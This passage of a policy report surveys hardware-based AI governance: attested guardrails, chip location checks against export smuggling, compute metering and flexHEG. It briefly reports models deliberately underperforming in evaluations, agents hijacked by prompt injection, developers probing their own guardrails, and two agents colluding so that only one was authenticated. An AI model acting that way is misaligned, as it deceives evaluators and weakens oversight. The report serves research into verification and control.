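In the version Jin and colleagues demonstrated on the messaging app Telegram, the signed data also left out the user's question, so a dishonest developer could present a signed reply to one question as the answer to another.

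Jin and colleagues say that proof-of-guardrail "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety", for three reasons:

- **Guardrails make mistakes.** In their tests Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of unsafe content, and 41% of the content that it flagged as unsafe was harmless.
- **Developers can attack their own guardrails.** Because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can practise until something gets through. A financial news agent could then give misleading advice along with a valid proof.
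- **The private agent might bypass the guardrail.** If the public program has a security flaw, the agent could run its own commands inside the TEE. The researchers suggest letting developers load only text prompts, with no executable code.

They recommend that users demand proofs only for guardrails that the research community considers best practice, because most users cannot judge a guardrail from its code.

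### Why a certified score does not prove safety

A certified score shows that the test ran as recorded, but it does not make the test more informative. Suppose a model gives no toxic replies to 500 test prompts. Its true rate of toxic replies to similar prompts could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or 6,000 toxic replies a day if users sent a million such prompts daily. The test also provides little evidence about how the model responds to prompts unlike those it contains.

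The model may also behave differently during a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, which could hide a dangerous ability. A TEE would still certify the misleadingly low score.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) explain in *Who Governs the Machine?* why attestation reveals less about AI agents than about conventional software. If a program always follows a fixed path, a verifier who knows exactly which program is running can predict how it will behave. But an agent decides what to do as it runs, partly in response to what it reads, so a verifier cannot predict its actions from a measurement taken at the start.

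### What attested hardware adds to an agent's identity

AI agents increasingly log in to other companies' services to run software or make transactions. They identify themselves with credentials such as digital keys and certificates. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish four things that a credential might identify:

| Type of identity | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights and architecture |
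| Agent | A particular set-up, including its system prompt and tools |
| Workload | One running copy of the software |
| Delegated | Permission to act for a person or organisation |

Today's credentials mostly identify the running software or the account holder. They do not show which weights or system prompt an agent uses, so the agent could still present a valid credential after someone has replaced its model.

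Attested hardware can close part of this gap. The issuer can refuse a credential to any TEE whose measurements don't match an approved agent, and the TEE can keep the secret key inside itself. Other services then know that the agent started with approved code, and a thief who copies its files does not get the key. Attestation does not show that the agent is the only copy, because its operator can start the same approved software on many machines. Otsuka and colleagues point out that this matters where agents vote or contribute to reputation scores.

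Researchers have also designed systems that record what an agent does. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the Trusted Agent Platform, which runs several agents in one protected virtual machine and extends the protection to the GPU. For each action, the platform adds an entry to a tamper-evident log, linking the action to the agent's identity, its input and the rule that allowed it.

Kurtz and Krawiecka also suggest measuring an agent's tools when it starts, which would let other services check what the agent can do. They call this speculative, and it works only if the set of tools stays the same for the whole session. The measurement also misses dangerous combinations of tools. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends email may both be legitimate, but together they let an agent leak confidential documents.

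None of these measures detects an agent hijacked by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The agent's code, weights and credentials stay the same, so it still passes every check.

Agents also cannot be relied on to carry out the checks themselves. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents, told to authenticate each other, agreed that only one of them would be checked. Conventional software outside the model therefore has to enforce the checks.

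### The alternative: zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a particular result, without revealing its secret inputs. A developer could publish a commitment (similar to a hash) to a model's weights and attach a proof to every answer. A verifier could then confirm that the answer came from the committed weights, without seeing the weights or trusting the chip maker.

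The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proofs. According to Gloria Z, it slows a model down by several orders of magnitude. With a 1,000-fold slowdown, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take nearly three hours. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) also considers the overhead for frontier models to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
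|---|---|---|
| Extra running time | About 3% or less in Asad and Grunseid's best-configured GPU tests, plus signing | Several orders of magnitude |
| What the verifier has to trust | The chip maker, the chip's physical security and the measured software | The mathematics and the software that implements it |
| Can the weights stay secret from the verifier? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the prompt stay secret from the company running the model? | Yes, if the TEE's software is designed for it | Not with the proof alone |
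| Does it prove that the model is safe? | No | No |

Attestation is also easier to adapt. Duddu and colleagues wrote their checks in ordinary machine-learning code, whereas zero-knowledge proofs must be tailored to each model. Researchers are trying to make these proofs more efficient by proving only selected parts of a computation or by combining proofs with TEEs. Of the two methods, only attestation is currently fast enough for large models, but it requires trust in the hardware.

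### How close attested inference is to everyday use

*Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, rates twenty ways of governing AI models during inference, which is when a trained model is running. Ansari based the ratings on research papers and on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock.

| Mechanism | Rating | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attested inference in a TEE | Near-term (2–3 years) | The hardware is in production, but none of the four vendors offers this through its model service |
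| Workload certificate for each output | Requires R&D (5–10 years) | Research designs only |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Requires R&D (5–10 years) | Demonstrations on small models |
| Report of a model's test results | Currently deployable | Three vendors offer evaluation tools, but none signs the results |

Ansari blames the delay in attested inference on vendors' product decisions rather than missing technology. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning. These signatures let the companies' own systems recognise the text when a customer sends it back, but outsiders cannot use them to check which weights produced the final answer.

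The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. The vendor selection also omits some existing services. Gloria Z describes private AI products from Apple, WhatsApp and Tinfoil that already use attestation to show users what software will handle their data. These products are designed to prove privacy, though, and do not link answers to an audit score.

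The "near-term" rating also applies only if the company running the model cooperates. Ansari found no mechanism among the twenty that would be adequate if a highly capable state were running the model and trying to cheat.

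## Can a chip prove where it is?

A chip can prove that it is within a certain distance of a trusted server, which is sometimes enough to show which country it is in. A GPU's attestation report does not include its location, but in ping-based location verification, a verifier times how long the chip takes to send a signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. This method does not identify the building the chip is in or the person using it.

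Smuggling is the main reason for interest in the method. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that chips were being diverted. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026), Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was taking place.

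Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, gives a figure of 140,000 for 2024 alone. Such figures come from statistical models that rely on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, but these show only the minimum amount of smuggling.

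*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business on 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million reached China through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork. Investigators reconstruct such cases from shipping and payment records, often years later. Location checks are meant to reveal a missing chip sooner.

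### Timing a signed reply

The trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce and returns it, and the landmark records how long the exchange took. If signals travel at speed $v$ and the round trip takes time $t$, the distance $d$ between the landmark and the chip satisfies

$$d \le \frac{v \times t}{2}.$$

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, in case the operator has a radio link faster than fibre. That raises the limit to 1,500 km.

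Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur buys chips and the nearest landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km away. If a chip replies in 6 milliseconds, it is within 600 km of Singapore, or within 900 km on the cautious assumption that the signal travels at the full speed of light. Either limit rules out mainland China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so even at that speed a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

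Each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. The circles are always larger than necessary because cables do not run straight, routers queue traffic, and the chip takes time to sign.

Alpay and Alpay tested whether reply times could verify the location of a rented cloud GPU. They checked the times against its true location and 11 false data-centre locations around the world. The times ruled out nine of the false locations and were consistent with the true one. One of the 169 servers that responded gave a physically impossible result, probably because its own registered location was wrong. They could discard that result because it conflicted with the others, but a scheme with only a few servers would have to check their locations carefully.

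The chip can also start the exchange itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which sets out the flexHEG design, suggests that a chip could time a landmark's reply without identifying itself and then sign a statement that it is in a permitted area. The owner would not have to reveal even an approximate position, but the verifier would have to trust the chip's timing.

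### Why delay can only add distance

An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that this enlarges the area where the chip might be and may itself look suspicious. The operator cannot make the chip seem nearer, because that would require signing the nonce, a random number, before it arrived.

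The argument holds only if the verifier uses the reply time solely to set a maximum distance. Some location software instead calculates a position by assuming that a slower reply means a more distant machine. An operator can mislead such software by adding a different delay for each landmark.

A verifier also has to decide how slow a reply it will accept. Honest replies vary with network traffic, and a strict limit would reject many honest chips. A loose limit gives a smuggler room to move a chip abroad and pass its replies through a cable to the approved site. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate the distance that a smuggler could hide as

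$$d_{\text{hide}} = \frac{v\,(T - T_{\min})}{2},$$

where $T$ is the slowest reply the verifier accepts and $T_{\min}$ is the fastest honest reply. Each millisecond between the two hides about 100 km of fibre.

One proposal is to put a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU, so that replies avoid the operator's server and the public internet. Each approved site would have its own 5G cell, run by a licensed carrier. Simulations covered 20,000 checks on ordinary 5G and 20,000 on a low-latency version, with the limit set so that 99.9% of honest replies would pass.

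| | Ordinary 5G | Low-latency 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply | 17.1 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Slowest reply accepted | 56.4 ms | 5.7 ms |
| Gap between them | 39.3 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Distance a smuggler could hide, estimated by the formula | about 3,900 km | about 260 km |
| Relay distance from which every simulated reply was too slow | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that every relayed reply is as fast as the fastest honest one. In the simulated relays, ordinary 5G would have exposed a move from Singapore to Shenzhen, but at 1,000 km the verifier rejected only 0.4% of replies. The low-latency result is much better, but it comes from simulating one chip with no other traffic on the network. Chips already sold do not have the radio.

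The simulation also shows why a verifier should not act on a single late reply. With a limit that 99.9% of honest replies meet, an honest chip fails about one check in a thousand. If one failure had disabled a chip permanently, 11 of the 20 honest chips in the low-latency simulation would have stopped working within 1,000 checks. A rule that flagged a chip after nine failures in 1,000 checks flagged none of the honest chips, 14 of the 20 chips relayed over 50 km, and all the chips relayed over 100 km or more.

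### Identifying the chip without its key

The timing shows only that whatever signed the reply was nearby. If someone extracts a chip's key and installs it on an ordinary computer in the approved data centre, that computer will answer every challenge on time even after they ship the chip elsewhere.

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) notes that laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might recover a key from an Nvidia GPU. It proposes identifying the chip by its manufacturing imperfections instead.

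Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter over many rounds. Small differences between chips affect which unit gets there first, so the order serves as a fingerprint. A random number, called a seed, sets which threads take part and how long each one waits. The same chip therefore gives a different fingerprint for each seed. The scheme has two stages:

1. Before a chip is sold, someone runs the program on it with many seeds and records the fingerprints.
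2. Later, the verifier sends one of the seeds, times the reply and compares the fingerprint with the recorded one. The verifier never uses that seed again, because the operator could have saved the answer.

Tee and Happel tested 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, with ten runs for each of two seeds on every GPU, or 480 runs in total. From each set of ten, they recorded eight runs as fingerprints and used the other two for testing. A single test run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they ran the program twice and kept the better match, accuracy rose to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

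The result is promising for identification, but 24 chips is a tiny sample for a system that might have to tell hundreds of thousands apart. Tee and Happel say that fingerprints still need to be tested for stability after a chip is transported, restarted or run at a different temperature. An attacker might also learn to simulate a chip well enough to forge its answers.

The program's running time is a further difficulty. It is about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation is 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2,900 km of fibre. An operator who sped the program up slightly, for instance by overclocking the chip, could use the time saved to hide a move to another country. The experiment did not test location.

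Checking a chip every day for five years would require about 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, the manufacturer would spend nearly 12 hours recording each chip's fingerprints before selling it.

### How pings compare with satellites, software and inspectors

*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the main ways of locating chips. Tavenner's article is an interview about the findings with Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the study with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen.

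The study required methods to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It examined five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory tools and geolocation. The last three rows of this table fall under geolocation.

| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the data centre | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
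| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory tools | Software keeps a record of the owner's chips | No |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver calculates its position from satellite signals | No |
| Network topology | The verifier infers the location from the networks the chip connects to | No |
| Ping-based verification | Landmarks time the chip's signed replies | Yes |

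All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. Satellite positioning is much more precise than timing pings, but AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that an attacker can fake the signals and that a data centre's walls often block them. Nvidia has nevertheless patented a satellite-based method. Network topology has a similar weakness, because an operator can route a chip's traffic through another country.

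Physical inspections meet the criteria, but each one covers only one site on one day, a weakness the smuggler in the CNAS example exploited. Landmarks could check the same chips every hour.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings, though this result doesn't establish how much smuggling either method would prevent. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up suspicious results. It would let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, at least at first.

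### What limits ping-based checks

Feldgoise told Tavenner that ping-based verification has "serious limitations" even though it came out best in the study. One is its accuracy, which CSET estimates at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small delays matter. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell which side of the border a chip is on if the data centre is close to it.

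R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique from a free-market think tank, draws attention to other problems in the CSET study. Some of the chips under export control have no TEE to hold the signing key. A worldwide system would need between 39 and 500 landmark servers. The designers would also have to choose where in the chip to sign the replies:

- Signing in software costs least but is the least secure.
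- Signing in hardware is the most secure but cannot be added to chips already in use.
- Signing in firmware is a compromise between the two, and CSET recommends it.

R Street argues that this compromise would weaken the chips, because giving the TEE a network connection would open a new way to attack the data inside, and that attackers could also target the landmarks. The risk to the landmarks seems easier to contain, since overloading one would stop it checking chips but would not make a distant chip look close. The risk to the TEE depends on the design. GPUs already sign nonces for ordinary attestation, with the server's software relaying the messages, so a location check does not necessarily need a new connection into the TEE.

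A chip also has to be switched on and connected before it can reply. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. No landmark could locate those chips while they were in storage. A smuggler could also keep a chip offline, though the verifier would notice that it wasn't replying. A missing reply is weaker evidence than a late one, because chips that haven't been smuggled also break down or lose their connection.

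For these reasons, CSET treats location checks as a source of leads. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, can start an investigation from a missing or distant chip. The checks also make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise thinks no one can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

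Companies already locate chips this way, at least when the owner cooperates. Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres for security.

Nvidia announced a service for its customers in December 2025, now called Fleet Intelligence. Its main purpose is maintenance. The customer installs a program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends measurements to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to Nvidia, these cover:

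- how heavily the GPUs and their memory are being used
- the condition of the connections between GPUs
- overheating and hardware errors
- software settings that differ between machines.

A dashboard shows the customer its GPUs, grouped by physical or cloud location. Nvidia has also included integrity checks and attestation. The agent's code is open source, and Converge Digest reports that the service is free and works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems.

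Nvidia's location feature uses the same principle as ping-based verification. According to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a December 2025 Reuters report in The Standard, it uses the GPUs' confidential-computing features and the time they take to communicate with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said it would be about as precise as other internet-based location services.

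The service was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use it (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) says the tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by BIS. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

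Nvidia said in its announcement that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. According to TechRound, the company also said that its servers cannot send data back to a GPU or switch one off. Fleet Intelligence can therefore report that a chip may be in the wrong country, but someone else has to act on that information.

Rajaraman and colleagues point out another weakness: the operator controls the agent and can disable or remove it. This hardly mattered while the service was optional, because a smuggler would not have installed it. Under the new rule, a neocloud that stops reporting breaks its agreement with Nvidia, and the breach is noticeable. But the rule applies to companies that identify themselves as cloud providers. It does not obviously cover a shell company that buys servers from a reseller under false paperwork, which is how many smuggled chips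 leave the supply chain.

Nvidia may be able to do more than it has said in public. The Chip Security Act, a proposed US law, would require location checks. In March 2026, a trade association that includes Nvidia called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

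### Knowing where a chip is but not who uses it

A company in Beijing can rent chips in Singapore over the internet. Every chip would pass a location check, but the company could still train a model that the export controls were meant to prevent. An article in Tech Policy Press raises this objection, saying that a GPU in a Singapore server might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Crawford also notes that some Chinese companies use advanced chips without taking delivery of any.

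The objection is correct but limited. Neither the signed reply nor the rest of the GPU's report contains information about the customer. Better timing would not help, because the chip really is in Singapore.

Supporters of location checks can reply that other checks should cover the user. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, divide verification into three separate tasks:

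| Task | What the verifier wants to know |
|---|---|
| End-location | Are the chips still where they are allowed to be? |
| End-user | Are the organisations that buy or rent the computing power legitimate? |
| End-use | Is anyone using the computing power for a prohibited purpose? |

Pings help only with the first. A cloud provider is better placed to help with the second, since it has a contract with the customer and receives the payments. The Commerce Department's new rules on remote access move in this direction. Martin reports that Nvidia plans to apply the rules to GPU servers worldwide, and that they particularly affect its partners in Malaysia and Singapore.

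Who physically holds the chips also matters. A cloud provider can cut off a customer in Beijing when the rules change or the customer turns out to have lied, and a government can question the provider. Once the chips are in China, nobody outside can easily do either, and the new owner can take them apart to look for their keys. A location check helps keep chips where the other two kinds of check can be used, but it does not replace them.

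All three tasks need investigators, and BIS has few available. IAPS, the think tank that published Avellar and Grunewald's report, says that as of July 2026 the bureau was struggling to do its existing checks, largely because of a relatively small budget and outdated technology. A system that flagged thousands of chips a year would give the bureau more leads than it could follow up, unless Congress also paid for more staff.

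## Could chips report on training or enforce rules?

AI chips already count much of the work they do. But nobody has publicly demonstrated a chip whose counts a rival government could trust, or one that blocks its own use in a prohibited training run. Most designs for such chips exist only on paper.

### Adding up a training run

Compute metering measures how many arithmetic operations go into training a model. If all the chips are the same, the total is the number of chips, times each chip's top speed, times the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice (its utilisation), times the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days:

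$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3 \times 10^{25}.$$

This is three times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at $10^{26}$. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check the figures developers reported.

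Chips could supply the figures instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a meter in a protected part of the chip that signs its readings with the chip's own key. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power use, but they are debugging tools that firmware can access, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner.

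Another option is to count clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. They are easy to track and harder to tamper with, but they measure how long a chip ran, not how busy it was. In the example, the count would show only that the total was at most about $8 \times 10^{25}$.

### Why the total is an imperfect proxy for capability

Regulators use the total because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But training methods keep improving, so a given level of ability takes fewer operations to reach each year. A developer can also train a large model, keep it in-house and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays under the threshold. And a finished model can often solve harder problems by using more computation per answer, which doesn't count as training.

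Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the operations of the original training, yet it can change a model's behaviour drastically. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a commercial model's safety training. A compute meter is therefore better for finding training runs to investigate than for deciding which models are dangerous.

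### When a run is split across clusters

If the developer in the example spreads its 10,000 chips evenly over four sites, each site records about $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the EU threshold. The total is still $3 \times 10^{25}$, but a verifier has to know that the four sites are training one model. A developer can also split a run over time by saving the model partway through and presenting the rest of the training as a new project.

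Splitting a training run across sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Ansari reports that start-ups have now trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can work for the largest runs.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each chip keep a list of every chip that contributed to its results, with the number of operations each performed, and attach the list to any data it sends.

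The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips passed on only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000. The list records 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, so A gets the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data that chips exchange in training.

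A developer could still cheat by disguising a half-trained model as ordinary training data, which would reset the count. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for incoming data, or the system could hold it back for about three months. They estimate that reaching $10^{27}$ operations in stages would take at least 30 months if each run were limited to $10^{26}$. The delay would slow cheating but not prevent it, and honest developers would have to wait for new data or pay for audits.

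### Operating licences

An operating licence is a signed digital permit that a chip needs to keep working. When it expires, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new one. This is more reliable than sending a "stop" command, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command.

O’Gara and colleagues describe a licence that allows a set amount of work, which the chip meters. Three pieces of information in the licence prevent the obvious forms of cheating:

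| Part of the licence | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The issuer's signature | Forging a licence |
| A licence number, which must be higher than the last one used | Using the same licence twice |
| The chip's identity number | Using one chip's licence on another |

Intel's On Demand service already sells licences that unlock extra functions on a processor. A RAND proposal that Ansari describes would use licences in a similar way, reducing an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its normal performance.

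The issuer has to decide how long each licence should last. A three-month licence lets a smuggled chip run for up to three months after the issuer decides to cut it off. Shorter licences reduce the delay but give honest owners more work, especially if they keep their chips off the internet for security. If the licence limits clock cycles instead of time, an owner can leave chips idle and save up the allowance.

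### Limits on how many chips can be connected

Regulators could instead limit the size of clusters. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In a "fixed set", chips exchange data at full speed within a predefined group but only slowly with chips outside it. One proposal, which grew out of a US Commerce Department request for ideas, would limit outside traffic to less than 1 gigabyte per second, whereas an H100's fast links to neighbouring GPUs carry 900. With an adjustable cap, chips check each other's identities before they exchange data, and only a regulator can raise the number of chips that may connect.

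A fixed set of chips is awkward to run because chips in large clusters often fail, and the set has to accept replacements without also accepting unauthorised chips. Both designs are vulnerable if an attacker compromises a few chips and uses them to carry data between clusters. Training methods that need less communication are a bigger problem, and Ansari cites research in which such methods cut the bandwidth needed a hundredfold. O'Gara and colleagues expect licences to hold up better than cluster limits, since each chip needs a licence wherever it is.

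### The flexHEG design

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most ambitious of these proposals. It would put a small computer, called the guarantee processor, beside each AI chip or group of chips and seal them together in a protective enclosure. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the main reports on it.

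In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, an arrangement they call an interlock. The guarantee processor encrypts outgoing data and gives the keys only to approved chips, so it can identify which chips are working together. It can sign a certificate that the work followed a rule, without revealing the model. It can also block work that breaks the rule, if its owner or a regulator has set it up to do so.

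Petrie and Aarne think the quickest way to build an interlock is to adapt the network card that connects AI chips to the rest of the data centre. Cloud companies such as Amazon already use their own network cards for security.

#### What the guarantee processor inspects

| Source | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The chip's memory | The model's architecture, and snapshots for a later audit |
| Instructions sent to the chip | What kind of calculation it is doing |
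| Network traffic | Which chips are contributing to the same job |
| Performance counters | How many operations the chip has performed |
| Power use | The rough type of work, as a check on the other sources |

One chip's activity reveals little, because almost all AI work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. The developer's software would therefore declare each step as it happened, and the guarantee processor would repeat a random sample to check the declarations. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to be fast enough to check the work of one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell GPU. If the processor repeated one step in 192, and the operator could not predict which ones, software that misreported 1,000 steps would escape detection about 0.5% of the time.

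Analyzing the declarations is harder. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 chips would together produce about a gigabyte of them every second, too much for each guarantee processor to store. The processors would have to divide up the analysis, and nobody has worked out how to do this for most rules. Operation counting is an exception because the lists are short.

#### How the rules change

The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough authorised parties have signed them. For example, five governments might hold keys, and any three could approve an update. Minor changes could need fewer signatures than major ones, and an update could change who has a vote.

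Owners might refuse to install an update they disliked. To prevent this, each operating licence could specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use. The governments could also agree on a set of basic permissions, called a baseline ruleset, that no update can take away. For example, it might allow any work on a small cluster. But if someone finds a security flaw in the baseline, nobody can force owners to install the fix.

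#### How it responds to tampering

Sensors monitor the enclosure for attempts to open it, and a battery keeps them running if someone cuts the power. If they detect an attempt, the system erases its secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign certificates. It could also destroy the AI chip, for instance by discharging capacitors into it or igniting a thin layer of reactive material on its surface. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping this system separate from the guarantee processor so nobody can trigger it remotely.

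Destruction is necessary only if the chip has to enforce rules against an owner who doesn't mind being caught. If the chip only reports on its use, a seal that reveals tampering may be enough, as long as inspectors can visit.

#### Why its designers want it open source

A government would be reluctant to install a rival's processor with a secret design in its most important data centres, because the processor might spy on them or shut them down. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes publishing the whole design. Each side could read the code, compile it and confirm that the result matches the update it has received. The chip would also send nothing out without its owner's permission.

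Publishing the design does not prove that a factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing the scans with the published design. Another option is to use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree. The design of the AI chip itself could stay secret, since the interlock checks the chip's work from outside. Nvidia would not have to publish its GPU designs, which makes the proposal more realistic.

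#### What the designers now doubt

The original idea was for chips to enforce the rules by themselves, so no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) argued that software without exploitable bugs is possible, citing a US military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017.

By April 2025, Dalrymple and his co-authors had concluded that the full version was probably infeasible, at least at first. Software bugs were one problem. Another was that a chip used to search a program for security flaws cannot detect whether its user wants to fix them or exploit them. Early versions would probably also need occasional inspections, and inspectors need to know where the chips are.

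### What has been built

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a proof of concept using off-the-shelf parts. Each unit was to cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor, and was not meant to meet every security requirement. A memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set a target of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use in fine detail. But in April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had manufactured the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks.

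Some of the components already exist separately. Network cards can encrypt 800 gigabits per second. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell security processors in enclosures with the highest US government rating for tamper protection. An enclosure for AI chips would be harder to build, since it would have to release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. The main missing parts are that enclosure, a guarantee processor that outsiders can trust, and software that can check complicated rules.

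Petrie and Aarne expect a serious development effort to cost $10 million to $100 million. They think deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts fit existing data centres easily. If chip makers have to build flexHEG into new chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate that those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the older ones in frontier AI development. Even if a manufacturer started today, that would happen in the second half of 2030 at the earliest, well after the 2027 date in their design goals.

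### Twenty mechanisms, rated

Ansari's April 2026 paper rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and the organisations that control it. These are different from the twenty inference mechanisms in Ansari's later paper. The paper's four-point scale is based on technology readiness levels, a nine-step measure from basic idea to working product. Some mechanisms appear more than once because a simple version is closer to use than a robust one.

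| Rating | Readiness level | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Cloud providers' usage records; identifying AI training on cooperative customers' machines; rough power monitoring; tracking chips through trade data; physical inspection; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; legal reporting of large training runs |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Identity checks on cloud customers; software-based location checks; chip registries; attestation with commercial TEEs; limits on cluster size outside the chip; broader controls on chipmaking supplies; identifying AI training that someone is trying to hide |
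| Requires R&D | 2–3 | On-chip compute metering; attestation of training that could withstand a hostile state; proof of how a model was trained; flexHEG; off-switches in the chip; remote disablement; licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval; connection limits built into chips |

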